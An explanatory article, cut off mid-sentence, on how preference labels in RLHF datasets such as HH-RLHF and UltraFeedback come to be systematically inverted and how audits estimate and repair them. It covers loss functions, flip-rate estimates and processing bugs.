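# Systematically inverted labels in preference datasets and how to detect them

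## What is an inverted preference label?

An inverted preference label is a label in a language model's training data that marks the worse of two responses as the better one. Companies that build chatbots collect many comparisons in which a person or another AI system (the labeler) reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks one. Training then makes responses like the picked one more likely, so an inverted label trains the model toward the worse response.

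Systematic inversions are wrong labels that recur predictably because of who gave the label, what the responses look like, or how a program stored the answer. They can do more harm than the same number of random errors, but they are easier to repair in principle, since whatever predicts an error can help correct it. Researchers have addressed the problem with statistical methods from crowdsourcing, which estimate how reliable each labeler is, and with training losses that tolerate a share of wrong labels.

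### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one of them marked as better by the labeler. Datasets commonly store the response marked as better under the name "chosen" and the other under "rejected".

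In one pair from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, a user who has been asking for date ideas says board games are a great one and asks for other recommendations. In one response, the assistant calls itself an expert on board games and offers to help design a custom game. In the other, it suggests dancing, a walk on the beach, a hike, cooking together or taking a class. The labeler chose the first. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) reread part of the dataset by hand and classify this label as a plain mistake. They point out that the user might have wanted more board games or different activities, and the chosen response names neither.

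To turn choices into a training signal, developers need a rule that ties a choice to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to the same prompt $x$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their quality scores, which nobody observes directly, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2)$ is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into this probability, so equal scores give 50% and a two-point lead for $y_1$ gives 88%.

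A reward model is a network that learns such scores from the pairs. Its training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ is the response the labeler marked as better (the "winner"), and $y_l$ is the other response (the "loser"). $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

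Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The form is the same as before, but the score $s_\theta$ now comes from the language model itself:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

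$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, normally the starting version of the model. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the reference. A response has a positive score if the model in training gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. In both losses, the margin is the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair.

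Neither formula accounts for the chance that $y_w$ and $y_l$ are swapped. For the date question, $y_w$ is the board-game response, so training on either loss will raise its score. The gradient makes the problem worse because it weights each pair by $\sigma$(loser's score − winner's score), which is large when the model's ranking contradicts the label. This is sensible when labels are correct, since it focuses training on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. But if a model already scores the truly better response two points higher, a correct label on that pair has weight 0.12 and an inverted label has weight 0.88, about seven times as much.

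### Wrong by which standard?

Whether a response is "worse" depends on the standard used, such as expert judgment, factual correctness, or the written guidelines given to labelers. A label can be right by one standard and inverted by another. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training labels, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one response complies while the other declines. A labeler who prefers the response that complies can be applying the training priority correctly, even though the label is inverted by the evaluation standard.

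People's overall approval of a response can also differ from its factual correctness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for model outputs with their ratings of ten specific types of error. Six of the types contributed to the overall score, with refusal to answer weighted most heavily and factual errors and inconsistency weighted much less. A dataset can therefore accurately record what people like and still contain many labels that are inverted when judged by factual correctness.

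Deferring to experts may not settle which label is correct, because experts can disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined expert ratings in safety tests of mental-health AI. On one factor, the handling of boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, where 1 means that raters agree fully and a value near 0 means that a rating depends almost wholly on who gave it. The experts disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a firm answer. In such a field, expert judgment can serve as a standard only once someone specifies which experts to use and which framework they should work from.

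Much of the statistical literature uses another standard, the label that the labeler would have given had nothing gone wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model labeling in two stages. A person forms an intention, and outside factors then sometimes flip it, with a probability that depends on the pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, likewise treat each recorded label as a possibly corrupted copy of a noise-free preference. This standard is mathematically convenient, but when a labeler sincerely prefers a confident falsehood, it counts the label as correct even though the label is inverted by the standard of fact. Two estimates of the flip rate (the fraction of a dataset's labels that are inverted) may therefore differ because they use different standards, and a flip rate is hard to interpret unless its standard is stated.

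### Random error, ties and disagreement

A random error is a wrong label that nothing recorded in the dataset predicts. Whether an error counts as random or systematic therefore depends partly on what the dataset records. If a labeler misreads the instructions and gets most pairs wrong, the errors are easy to trace when each label has a labeler ID, but look random without one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers distortions within a single rater, which arise when the rater's state changes during the work. Fatigue late in a session would be an example, and only a dataset that stores the time or order of the labels could reveal it.

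In a tied pair, neither response is better, so the label cannot be inverted. The labelers of HH-RLHF could not answer that both responses were bad, so they had to pick a winner even when there was none. In one pair that Yeh and colleagues reproduce, a user planning to rob a neighbor's house asks whether to go late at night, and both responses help with the plan. Judged by harmlessness, no label on that pair could be right or inverted. Ties also occur between harmless responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, scored HH-RLHF pairs with ten reward models and averaged the margins. The average was 0.0027 for a pair in which both responses to a request for an outdoor running routine ask what kind the user wants. It was 9.16 for a pair in which one response withholds a singer's home address and the other supplies one. AI labelers also encounter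 ties. Yeh and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked repeatedly about two subtly different responses, may pick each about half the time.

Honest disagreement is also different, since each labeler may be right for someone. For example, when a user asks for more things to see in San Diego, one response recommends Legoland and the zoo, and the other recommends shopping and craft beer. Yeh and colleagues sorted the pairs on which annotators agreed least and traced 37% to different thresholds for what counts as good enough, 29% to different criteria, 28% to the subjectivity of the question, and 2% to plain mislabeling. That 2% is not a flip rate, because when every second reader notices a blunder, they agree with each other, and the pair seldom turns up among the disputed ones.

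Other labels have no opinion behind them. People answer survey questions on which they hold no view, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers do the same. In the two datasets they examined, the labelers' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This does not show which verdict was correct, but it does show that careless or empty answers cannot be assumed to be random and average out.

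### Labelers, pairs and files

Systematic inversion can come from the labeler. A conscientious worker who believes that the task is to click the response that needs more editing will invert nearly every label. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) calls such people unintentionally malicious, because they produce the same labels as someone who knows the right answer and deliberately reports the other. Researchers have long accounted for labelers like these. *GPM* (2020), a statistical model of annotator behavior, was tested on simulated crowds in which a fifth of the annotators misbehaved, some by labeling at random, some by repeating themselves and some by inverting. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which studies simulated control tasks rather than chatbots, gives each labeler a trust value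 that is positive if their labels track quality, near zero if they are random and negative if they are inverted. A negative value makes the training reverse that person's labels.

An inversion can also come from the pair of responses being compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "confidence bias", people's preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common sources of error in preference data. For example, suppose labelers compare two answers to whether antibiotics cure a cold. One explains smoothly that a five-day course will clear it up, while the other says haltingly that antibiotics do not act on viruses. If most labelers pick the smooth answer, they make the same mistake, which is a shared inversion. Adding more such labelers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If five people each independently have a 30% chance of being right, their majority is right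 16% of the time, compared with 84% if each has a 70% chance.

Labels are inverted only when they are more likely to be wrong than right, and weak judgment often doesn't make them that unreliable. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers compared answers for accuracy. On the Elo scale, the rating system from chess, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. Under Elo's logistic rule, which is like Bradley–Terry's, an 8-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons. The workers could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but they didn't favor the incorrect ones, so reversing their labels would have gained nothing.

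Finally, data processing may invert the labels even when every labeler judged correctly. For example, the InstructGPT contractors ranked responses with 1 as the best. A program that converts such rankings into pairs must treat lower numbers as better. If it does the opposite, every "chosen" response in the dataset is the worse one, and a single ranking of nine responses produces 36 inverted pairs. Comparing labelers with one another won't reveal the error, because it reverses all their labels alike, but reading twenty pairs by hand usually will. An error confined to one batch or one field is harder to notice, since most of any sample will look correct.

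### How much information an inverted label carries

Suppose the better response is equally likely to be either of the two, and a labeler is right with probability $p$ whichever it is. Information theory gives the amount that one label tells about the truth, in bits:

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.9$ the two products add up to −0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits. For $p = 0.1$ the products swap values, so the sum is the same.

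| Share of labels that are right | Bits per label | After reversing every label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 10% right |
| 70% | 0.12 | 30% right |
| 50% | 0 | 50% right |
| 30% | 0.12 | 70% right |
| 10% | 0.53 | 90% right |

If a labeler who is right 10% of the time picks response A, response B is better with probability 90%. A labeler who is right half the time is no help in deciding which response is better. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, based their ranking of annotators on this fact. They write $\alpha$ for the chance of labeling a true 1 as 1 and $\beta$ for the chance of labeling a true 0 as 0. Then $\alpha + \beta - 1$ is zero for someone who labels at random and negative for someone who flips labels. Their score is the square of this quantity, so the 90% labeler and the 10% labeler both receive 0.64. *Evaluating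 Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) simulated adversaries who flipped the true label at varying rates and found that their scores were similarly symmetric around a flip probability of one half.

This holds only if we know which kind of labeler gave the label. If a labeler is equally likely to be someone who is right 90% of the time or someone who is right 10% of the time, a single label from them is correct with probability one half and carries no information. Methods that estimate each labeler's reliability are used to find out which kind they are.

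Inverted labels that go unnoticed cancel correct ones. If 20 of 100 labels are inverted, they cancel 20 of the 80 correct labels and leave a net 60. Suppose careful labelers would prefer the better response with probability $p$, and a fraction $f$ of the labels flip at random. The better response is then preferred in an expected $(1-f)p + f(1-p)$ of the labels. With $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, this is 0.74, and the margin that a Bradley–Terry reward model learns between the two responses falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. The margin is zero at $f = 0.5$ and changes sign above that.

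A flip rate of 20%, scattered evenly, halves the margin in this example but leaves the order of the responses intact. If the same number of inverted labels all fall on one recognizable fifth of the pairs, such as those with a fluent wrong answer, the model learns the reverse order on those pairs and the right order on the rest. If instead one labeler in five inverts every label and the pairs are assigned at random, the effect on a training procedure that ignores who labeled what is the same as that of evenly scattered flips. But an analyst with the labeler IDs could reverse that person's labels and lose no data.

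Wang and colleagues found labels in real data that appeared to be inverted and became useful when flipped. They sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by the average margin of their ten reward models, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model on each group. Purely random labels would have produced models with roughly chance accuracy. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and retraining them with flipped labels improved their performance. Some of this effect is guaranteed by the sorting, which selects pairs whose labels contradict the rest of the dataset, and those labels aren't necessarily wrong. GPT-4 also disagreed with most of the original labels on the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins, matching only 16.4% of them, though its judgment is another imperfect standard.

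Agreement among labelers is not enough to tell whether their labels are correct or inverted. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If two people are each right with probability $p$, independently, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 72.6% when $p$ is about 84% or about 16%. The lower value is implausible for OpenAI's contractors, but the agreement rate alone does not rule it out. This is the sign ambiguity, in which reversing all the true answers and all the labelers' reliabilities together fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by assuming that reliable labelers outnumber inverted ones. The alternative is to obtain some pairs whose right answer is known in advance.

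## How many inverted labels do audits of real datasets find?

Audits of HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used public preference datasets, have found that anywhere from 7% to 39% of its labels are suspect. The figures differ mainly because the audits measure different things. HH-RLHF has no set of known correct answers, so each audit compares the labels with a substitute, such as reward model scores or a newer chatbot's judgments. A label that contradicts the substitute may be inverted, but the two responses may also be equally good, the choice may be a matter of taste, or the substitute may be wrong.

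### Reward models from outside the dataset

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the HH-RLHF labels with the scores of eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. For each pair, the study counted how many models scored the chosen response higher. None did for 7.1% of the pairs, and one to three did for another 18.7%, which together make up the study's headline figure of over 25%. The combined share was 39% among pairs collected to train harmlessness and 21% among those collected for helpfulness.

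Three annotators then reread 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. Unlike the original labelers, they could call both responses good or both bad, and they explained their choices. Some labels that none of the eight models supported were plainly wrong. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog what it needs, while the rejected one recommends a large dog bed, a pillow and toys.

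Within this no-agreement group, Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs where the majority of annotators also disagreed with the original label. They attributed 64% of these to mislabeling. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant, and the remaining 18% involved subjective questions or differing criteria and thresholds. These percentages are based on at most 40 pairs. But even if the 64% held for the whole group, its mislabeled pairs would make up only 4.6% of the dataset. Some labels with one to three supporters are surely inverted too, but in the harmlessness data the annotators often judged both responses in such pairs to be bad. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the flip rate.

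The group also tested whether the suspect labels hurt training. They flipped the labels that no reward model agreed with, dropped the low-agreement pairs from the harmlessness data, and trained Llama-3-8B on the result with DPO. GPT-4o compared its responses to 100 prompts with those of a model trained on the original data, and rated them at least as good 77% of the time. This suggests that the cleaning helped, although GPT-4o's preferences may resemble the reward models', and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of flipping from that of dropping.

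### Reward models trained on the labels they check

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's) was negative, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, with an average margin of −5.86, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected response gives a paragraph of sensible advice.

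Only part of this quarter looks inverted. In the flipping experiment, only models trained on the lowest fifth of the pairs did worse than chance. Those trained on the next fifth were right about half the time, as they would be if the labels carried no information. Similarly, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels on the validation pairs with the highest margins, but with only 54.4% on those with margins near zero.

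Honest labelers could also produce a figure of about 25% when the two responses are close in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler picks the worse response a quarter of the time when the better one scores 1.1 points higher. Even a perfect reward model would contradict those labels, but they are random errors rather than systematic inversions.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether correcting the suspect labels improves a chatbot. They flipped the 10% of labels with the lowest margins, trained a reward model on the corrected data, and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared this language model with one trained the same way on the original labels. For harmlessness, the model trained with the flipped labels won 66% of the comparisons and lost 10%. For helpfulness, it won 20% and lost 20%.

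Smoothing, which replaces the hard label with a probability that the label is right, did slightly better. Combined with a term that favors larger score gaps on clearer pairs, it won 69% and lost 7% for harmlessness, and won 24% and lost 16% for helpfulness. The peer-reviewed version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), computes the probability by applying the logistic function to the average margin. The label on the studying question, with a margin of −5.86, gets a probability of 0.003, which almost amounts to flipping it. A pair with a margin near zero gets a probability near 0.5, so training pulls its two scores together.

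### Why these audits are partly circular

A reward model learns the patterns that most of its training labels share, including mistakes. Suppose that one recognizable kind of pair has a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy right one, and labelers choose the wrong answer 70% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to score the fluent answer higher, so it will give negative margins to the 30% of labels that are correct and positive margins to the 70% that are inverted. An audit that flags negative margins would flag only the correct labels among these pairs, and flipping them would leave every label on these pairs inverted.

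Yeh and colleagues used outside models partly because such models are less likely to have learned the errors in HH-RLHF. But outside models have errors of their own, and the errors of the eight models aren't independent. Reward models of this kind typically learn from a few popular datasets, such as UltraFeedback, whose scores came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 overrated long answers, for example, all eight might score a long answer above a short one that was correctly labeled as better. Agreement among all eight is good evidence only to the extent that they would make different mistakes.

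### Two audits from 2026

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels in HH-RLHF that clash with the labels on similar pairs. They measured the probability a language model assigned to each pair's recorded label, then measured it again after showing the model a similar labeled pair. They did this with 15 neighbors of each pair. They treated a label as suspect if the neighbors shifted its probability unusually far, up or down, compared with the shifts for the pairs around it. Many of the labels whose probability fell looked ordinary on their own. Filters that score each pair in isolation before training missed over 99% of them.

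Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the 8,500 most suspect training pairs, each shown with the neighbor that contradicted it most. It judged 32.4% of these labels wrong, compared with 14.9% in a random sample of the training data and 18.4% in a random sample of the test data. The random samples are better for estimating how common wrong labels are in the whole dataset, because the suspect pairs were chosen for looking mislabeled.

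The flip rate is probably lower than even 15% to 18%. Gemini judged each label alongside its most contradictory neighbor, which may have made it more likely to call the label faulty. Some faulty labels also aren't inverted. When Song and colleagues repaired the training data, they flipped 2,890 of the confirmed errors and deleted 974 others as faulty on both sides. If the same proportions held in the random training sample, about 11% of its labels would be inverted.

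The choice of AI judge matters even more. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the test pairs again, and all three systems, including Gemini, agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test data, at least two of the three systems confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38.

As a further check, Song and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the full dataset with DPO and tracked how it scored different groups of pairs. By late in training, it scored the recorded winner higher in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors, even though it was training on those labels. The model kept improving on the suspect pairs that Gemini had cleared, as it did on the clean ones. Gemini had evidently picked out labels that conflict with what a model learns from the rest of the data. This check would miss an inversion shared by many labels, because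 a model learns it easily.

Repairing the labels raised accuracy on the original human test labels only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%, in one training run for each version of the data. Song and colleagues also found that other chatbots contradicted 73% to 83% of the test labels confirmed as errors, compared with about 37% of test labels overall. They caution that the chatbots' agreement may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

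Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that a classifier's predictions contradict. Their estimates vary enormously between datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
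| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |

The high figures may be due in large part to how the audit treated the data. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that they judged each response on its own. A mediocre response can be preferred over a bad one and rejected in favor of a good one, and a classifier that sees it alone has no information about the other response. A classifier that couldn't tell preferred responses from rejected ones would contradict about half of the labels even if all of them were right, and the figure for SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit, is close to half.

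A low rate doesn't prove that a dataset is sound, either. If one AI system supplies all the scores and makes the same mistake every time, a classifier can learn the mistake and then fail to flag it. UltraFeedback has a low rate here, although a processing bug gave top scores to some of its poor responses.

### Where the figure of 20 to 40% comes from

Papers on robust training often cite a noise rate of 20 to 40% in preference data. The range goes back to Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the truth, for example with the choice of a domain expert. The rates they collected from earlier papers measure something else:

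| Who or what gave the labels | Data | "Noise" | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% | Disagreement between people |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% | Disagreement with people |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% | Disagreement with people |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | About 41% | Disagreement with people |
| Reward models | Several datasets of human choices | 21–37% | Failure to predict a person's choice |

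The first row comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues of MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. Two human judges agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them, so the disagreement rates are 19% and 37%. The other rows treat human choices as correct. A high rate there means that a model predicted those choices badly, and isn't evidence that the people were wrong. None of these rates measures errors against experts' judgments.

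*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states that many recent studies have observed noise of 20 to 40%, and cites seven papers. These are the paper by Gao and colleagues and the six sources of its table, so the citations add no support for the range beyond that one compilation.

The closest figure to a comparison with experts is for HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, according to Wang and colleagues. That figure is consistent with very different rates of inversion. If there were no ties (pairs equal in quality) and the researchers were always right, 37% of the crowd workers' labels would be inverted. But if 74% of the pairs were ties, and the two groups chose at random on those and agreed on all the rest, agreement would also be 63% and no labels would be inverted.

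The truth is presumably between these extremes, since contested pairs are common. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". They dropped 10% of the tasks because the ratings were too far apart, and another 22% of the samples because the ratings averaged about zero. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing disagreement necessarily raises agreement, so the rise is not evidence that the remaining labels are correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that about 74% of the pairs in a collection drawn from more than 40 public sources had low "controversiality", which leaves roughly a quarter on which reasonable labelers might differ.

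### Near-chance scores on hard comparisons

The performance of reward models trained on these datasets is indirect evidence of problems in the data. RewardBench's Chat-Hard section tests whether a reward model can tell a great response from a good one. Guessing would score 50%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a finding by Shen and colleagues that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored below 55% when trained as a reward model on either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Larger Llama-3-70B reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or HelpSteer didn't exceed 60%. Llama-3-70B scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, so the model alone doesn't explain the weak results.

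Below a rate of 50%, scattered label errors shrink a reward model's margins without reversing them, so label noise, the usual explanation, explains the scores poorly. Shen and colleagues describe the four datasets they examined in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) as "extremely noise invariant", meaning that performance hardly depends on how many labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues, who added errors on purpose, found performance much more sensitive. Once more than 40% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate by 20 to 30 points. But even with 45% of the labels wrong, training produced a model that beat its starting version more often than not.

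The datasets may instead contain too few pairs that resemble the hard comparisons for a reward model to learn much about them. Or their labels may favor the worse response on hard pairs often enough to cancel out the correct labels. A score near 50% fits both explanations. Only a score clearly below 50% would suggest that most labels on such pairs are inverted. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both had low rates in the Cleanlab estimates and both produced weak reward models, so those estimates don't show which explanation is right.

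### Labelers who do worse than chance

None of these audits identifies a labeler who is consistently wrong more than half the time. Audits of HH-RLHF couldn't, because its public files contain conversations and choices but no labeler IDs. On this evidence, it is still an assumption that such labelers exist in real language data, though a natural one to make in simulations.

The nearest real example comes from robot control, where a formula gives the right answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with the true reward in tasks where a simulated robotic hand manipulates a pen. In one dataset, 60% of the labels contradicted the reward, and in another 55% did. Reversing every label in the first dataset would make 60% of them right, but a label at that accuracy carries only about 0.03 bits of information. The rates also pool all the labelers, so a few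 people may have inverted nearly everything, or many may have judged the movements by something other than the reward, such as smoothness.

Labeler IDs alone wouldn't be enough to identify people who invert their labels. Someone who guesses on 20 gold questions has about a 2% chance of getting five or fewer right. Among 1,000 people who guess, about 20 would score that badly and appear to be inverting their labels, so an analyst would have to retest them on new questions. Inconsistent labelers aren't necessarily inverting their labels either. PRISM, a preference dataset that does record who gave each label, contains labelers who contradict themselves, but haphazard answers move a person's accuracy toward 50% and can't by themselves make it reliably lower than that.

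## How do mistakes and sabotage invert labels?

In the clearest documented inversions, someone judged the responses correctly, but a program then stored or used the judgment backwards. People also invert labels themselves, by misunderstanding the task or, in one reported case, on purpose. Researchers have rarely measured how often this happens.

### Bottom scores stored as top scores

For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 critiqued several responses to each prompt and gave each one an overall score. It also rated each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The developers of Zephyr, an open chat model, used the overall scores to decide which response in a pair was "chosen".

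*Model Card for Notus 7B v1* describes how staff at Argilla, a data-annotation company, discovered that some of these scores were wrong. They sorted the dataset by the chosen response's score and read the examples at the top. Many had the maximum score of 10 but a harshly negative critique. A member of the project reported the bug on November 27, 2023. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) says that responses that had earned a score of 1 or less could appear in the data with a 10, an 8 or a 7.5.

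The bug report doesn't identify the faulty code. The numbers would fit a program that multiplied every score of 1 or less by ten, perhaps on the assumption that it was a fraction of full marks. A 1 would then become 10, a 0.8 would become 8 and a 0.75 would become 7.5. dvsrepo suggested dividing the affected scores by ten, which would undo this. Whatever the cause, one such error is enough to invert a label. The program that builds the pairs picks the response with the highest score, so a response that GPT-4 considered useless ranks above every better response to the same prompt.

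Another contributor ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques to find the affected examples. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a negative critique, and most of them needed correcting. Responses with scores from 8 up to 10 and very negative critiques seemed mostly acceptable on inspection. Argilla estimated that about 2,000 of the more than 62,000 records analyzed, or roughly 3%, were problematic. The count is approximate because the classifier also made mistakes, such as giving a 99% positive rating to a negative critique of a response with no output.

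The same contributor calculated the correlation between the scores and the tone of the critiques. With a cutoff at a score of 5, the correlation was 0.35, so higher scores tended to go with warmer critiques. With a cutoff at 9, which left 9,964 records, it was −0.60, so among the best-scored responses, higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques. The contributor could make this comparison only because UltraFeedback stores GPT-4's reasons along with its scores.

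Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four separate ratings, without waiting for repaired scores, and used them to train its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe. The chosen response changed in about half of the pairs. The bug can account for only a small part of that, so most of the changes must have come from replacing the overall scores with averaged ratings. Notus did slightly better than Zephyr on the AlpacaEval benchmark (91.42% against 90.60%) and slightly worse on MT-Bench (7.30 against 7.34). Argilla left open whether the overall scores, once repaired, would work better than the averaged ratings, so the effect of the bug remains unknown. Changing about half of the chosen responses barely moved these benchmarks, so they would probably not have revealed an inversion in 3% of the data.

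Editing can also invert a label that was originally correct. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark of when a chatbot should apply a preference it remembers about a user. Each pair contains one situation in which the preference applies and one in which it doesn't. The developers revised the situations in 107 of the 200 pairs, and two annotators then checked all the pairs without seeing the original labels. Both annotators' judgments matched the labels on all 93 unchanged pairs, but both contradicted the labels on 16 of the revised pairs (15%). These labels don't rank responses, but the same thing could happen in any preference dataset whose texts change after labeling.

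### Workers who had to pick the more harmful response

Anthropic collected the two parts of HH-RLHF under opposite instructions. It asked some crowd workers to seek help from a chatbot and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. It asked others to try to provoke harmful behavior ("red teaming") and choose the more harmful response (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

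Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that showing two responses per turn gave a worker twice as many chances to catch the model misbehaving. Continuing from the more harmful response also let the worker push the conversation further. But the reward model had to learn which response the workers found less harmful, so a program had to reverse every red-teaming label before it entered the training data.

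If a developer left out that step, all the harmlessness labels would be inverted, including 49% of all labels in the first batch. Because the conversations with inverted labels would be recognizable, a reward model would learn to favor helpful answers to ordinary questions and harmful answers to dangerous ones. Tests of helpfulness alone would not detect the error.

A developer could also reverse labels that already point the right way. Anthropic's public files use the common names "chosen" and "rejected", and a developer who knows that red-teaming workers chose the more harmful response might take "chosen" literally. The audit by Yeh and colleagues indicates that the public labels don't need reversing. At least half of their eight outside reward models supported the recorded label on 61% of the harmlessness pairs, which would be very unlikely if "chosen" meant "more harmful" throughout.

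A reward model can score below chance on a file whose labels are correct. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did "much worse than chance" on the other. A full answer to a dangerous question can be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, so a model trained on helpfulness will often contradict a correct harmlessness label. A developer who took the low accuracy as proof that the file was reversed, and flipped its labels, would invert labels that had been correct.

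Workers could also mix up the two rules. Bai and colleagues often invited red-teaming workers to switch to the helpfulness task, because the harmful content could be upsetting. Anyone who switched had to start choosing the better response instead of the worse one. The researchers checked how well workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, but didn't filter workers by label quality. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the red-teaming conversations, an average of 1.6% each. At that rate, one prolific worker who had the rule backwards would have inverted more than 600 of the 42,000 comparisons. Neither paper measures how often workers made this mistake.

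Bai and colleagues recommend that workers on future datasets choose the more beneficial response, because the red-teaming conversations drifted toward harm and contained too few examples of good behavior. This change would also remove the need to reverse the labels.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The labels can be correct and correctly stored, and training can still use them backwards. This happened at OpenAI, where Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these picks for RLHF. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model kept the English natural. The ideal result of this kind of training is:

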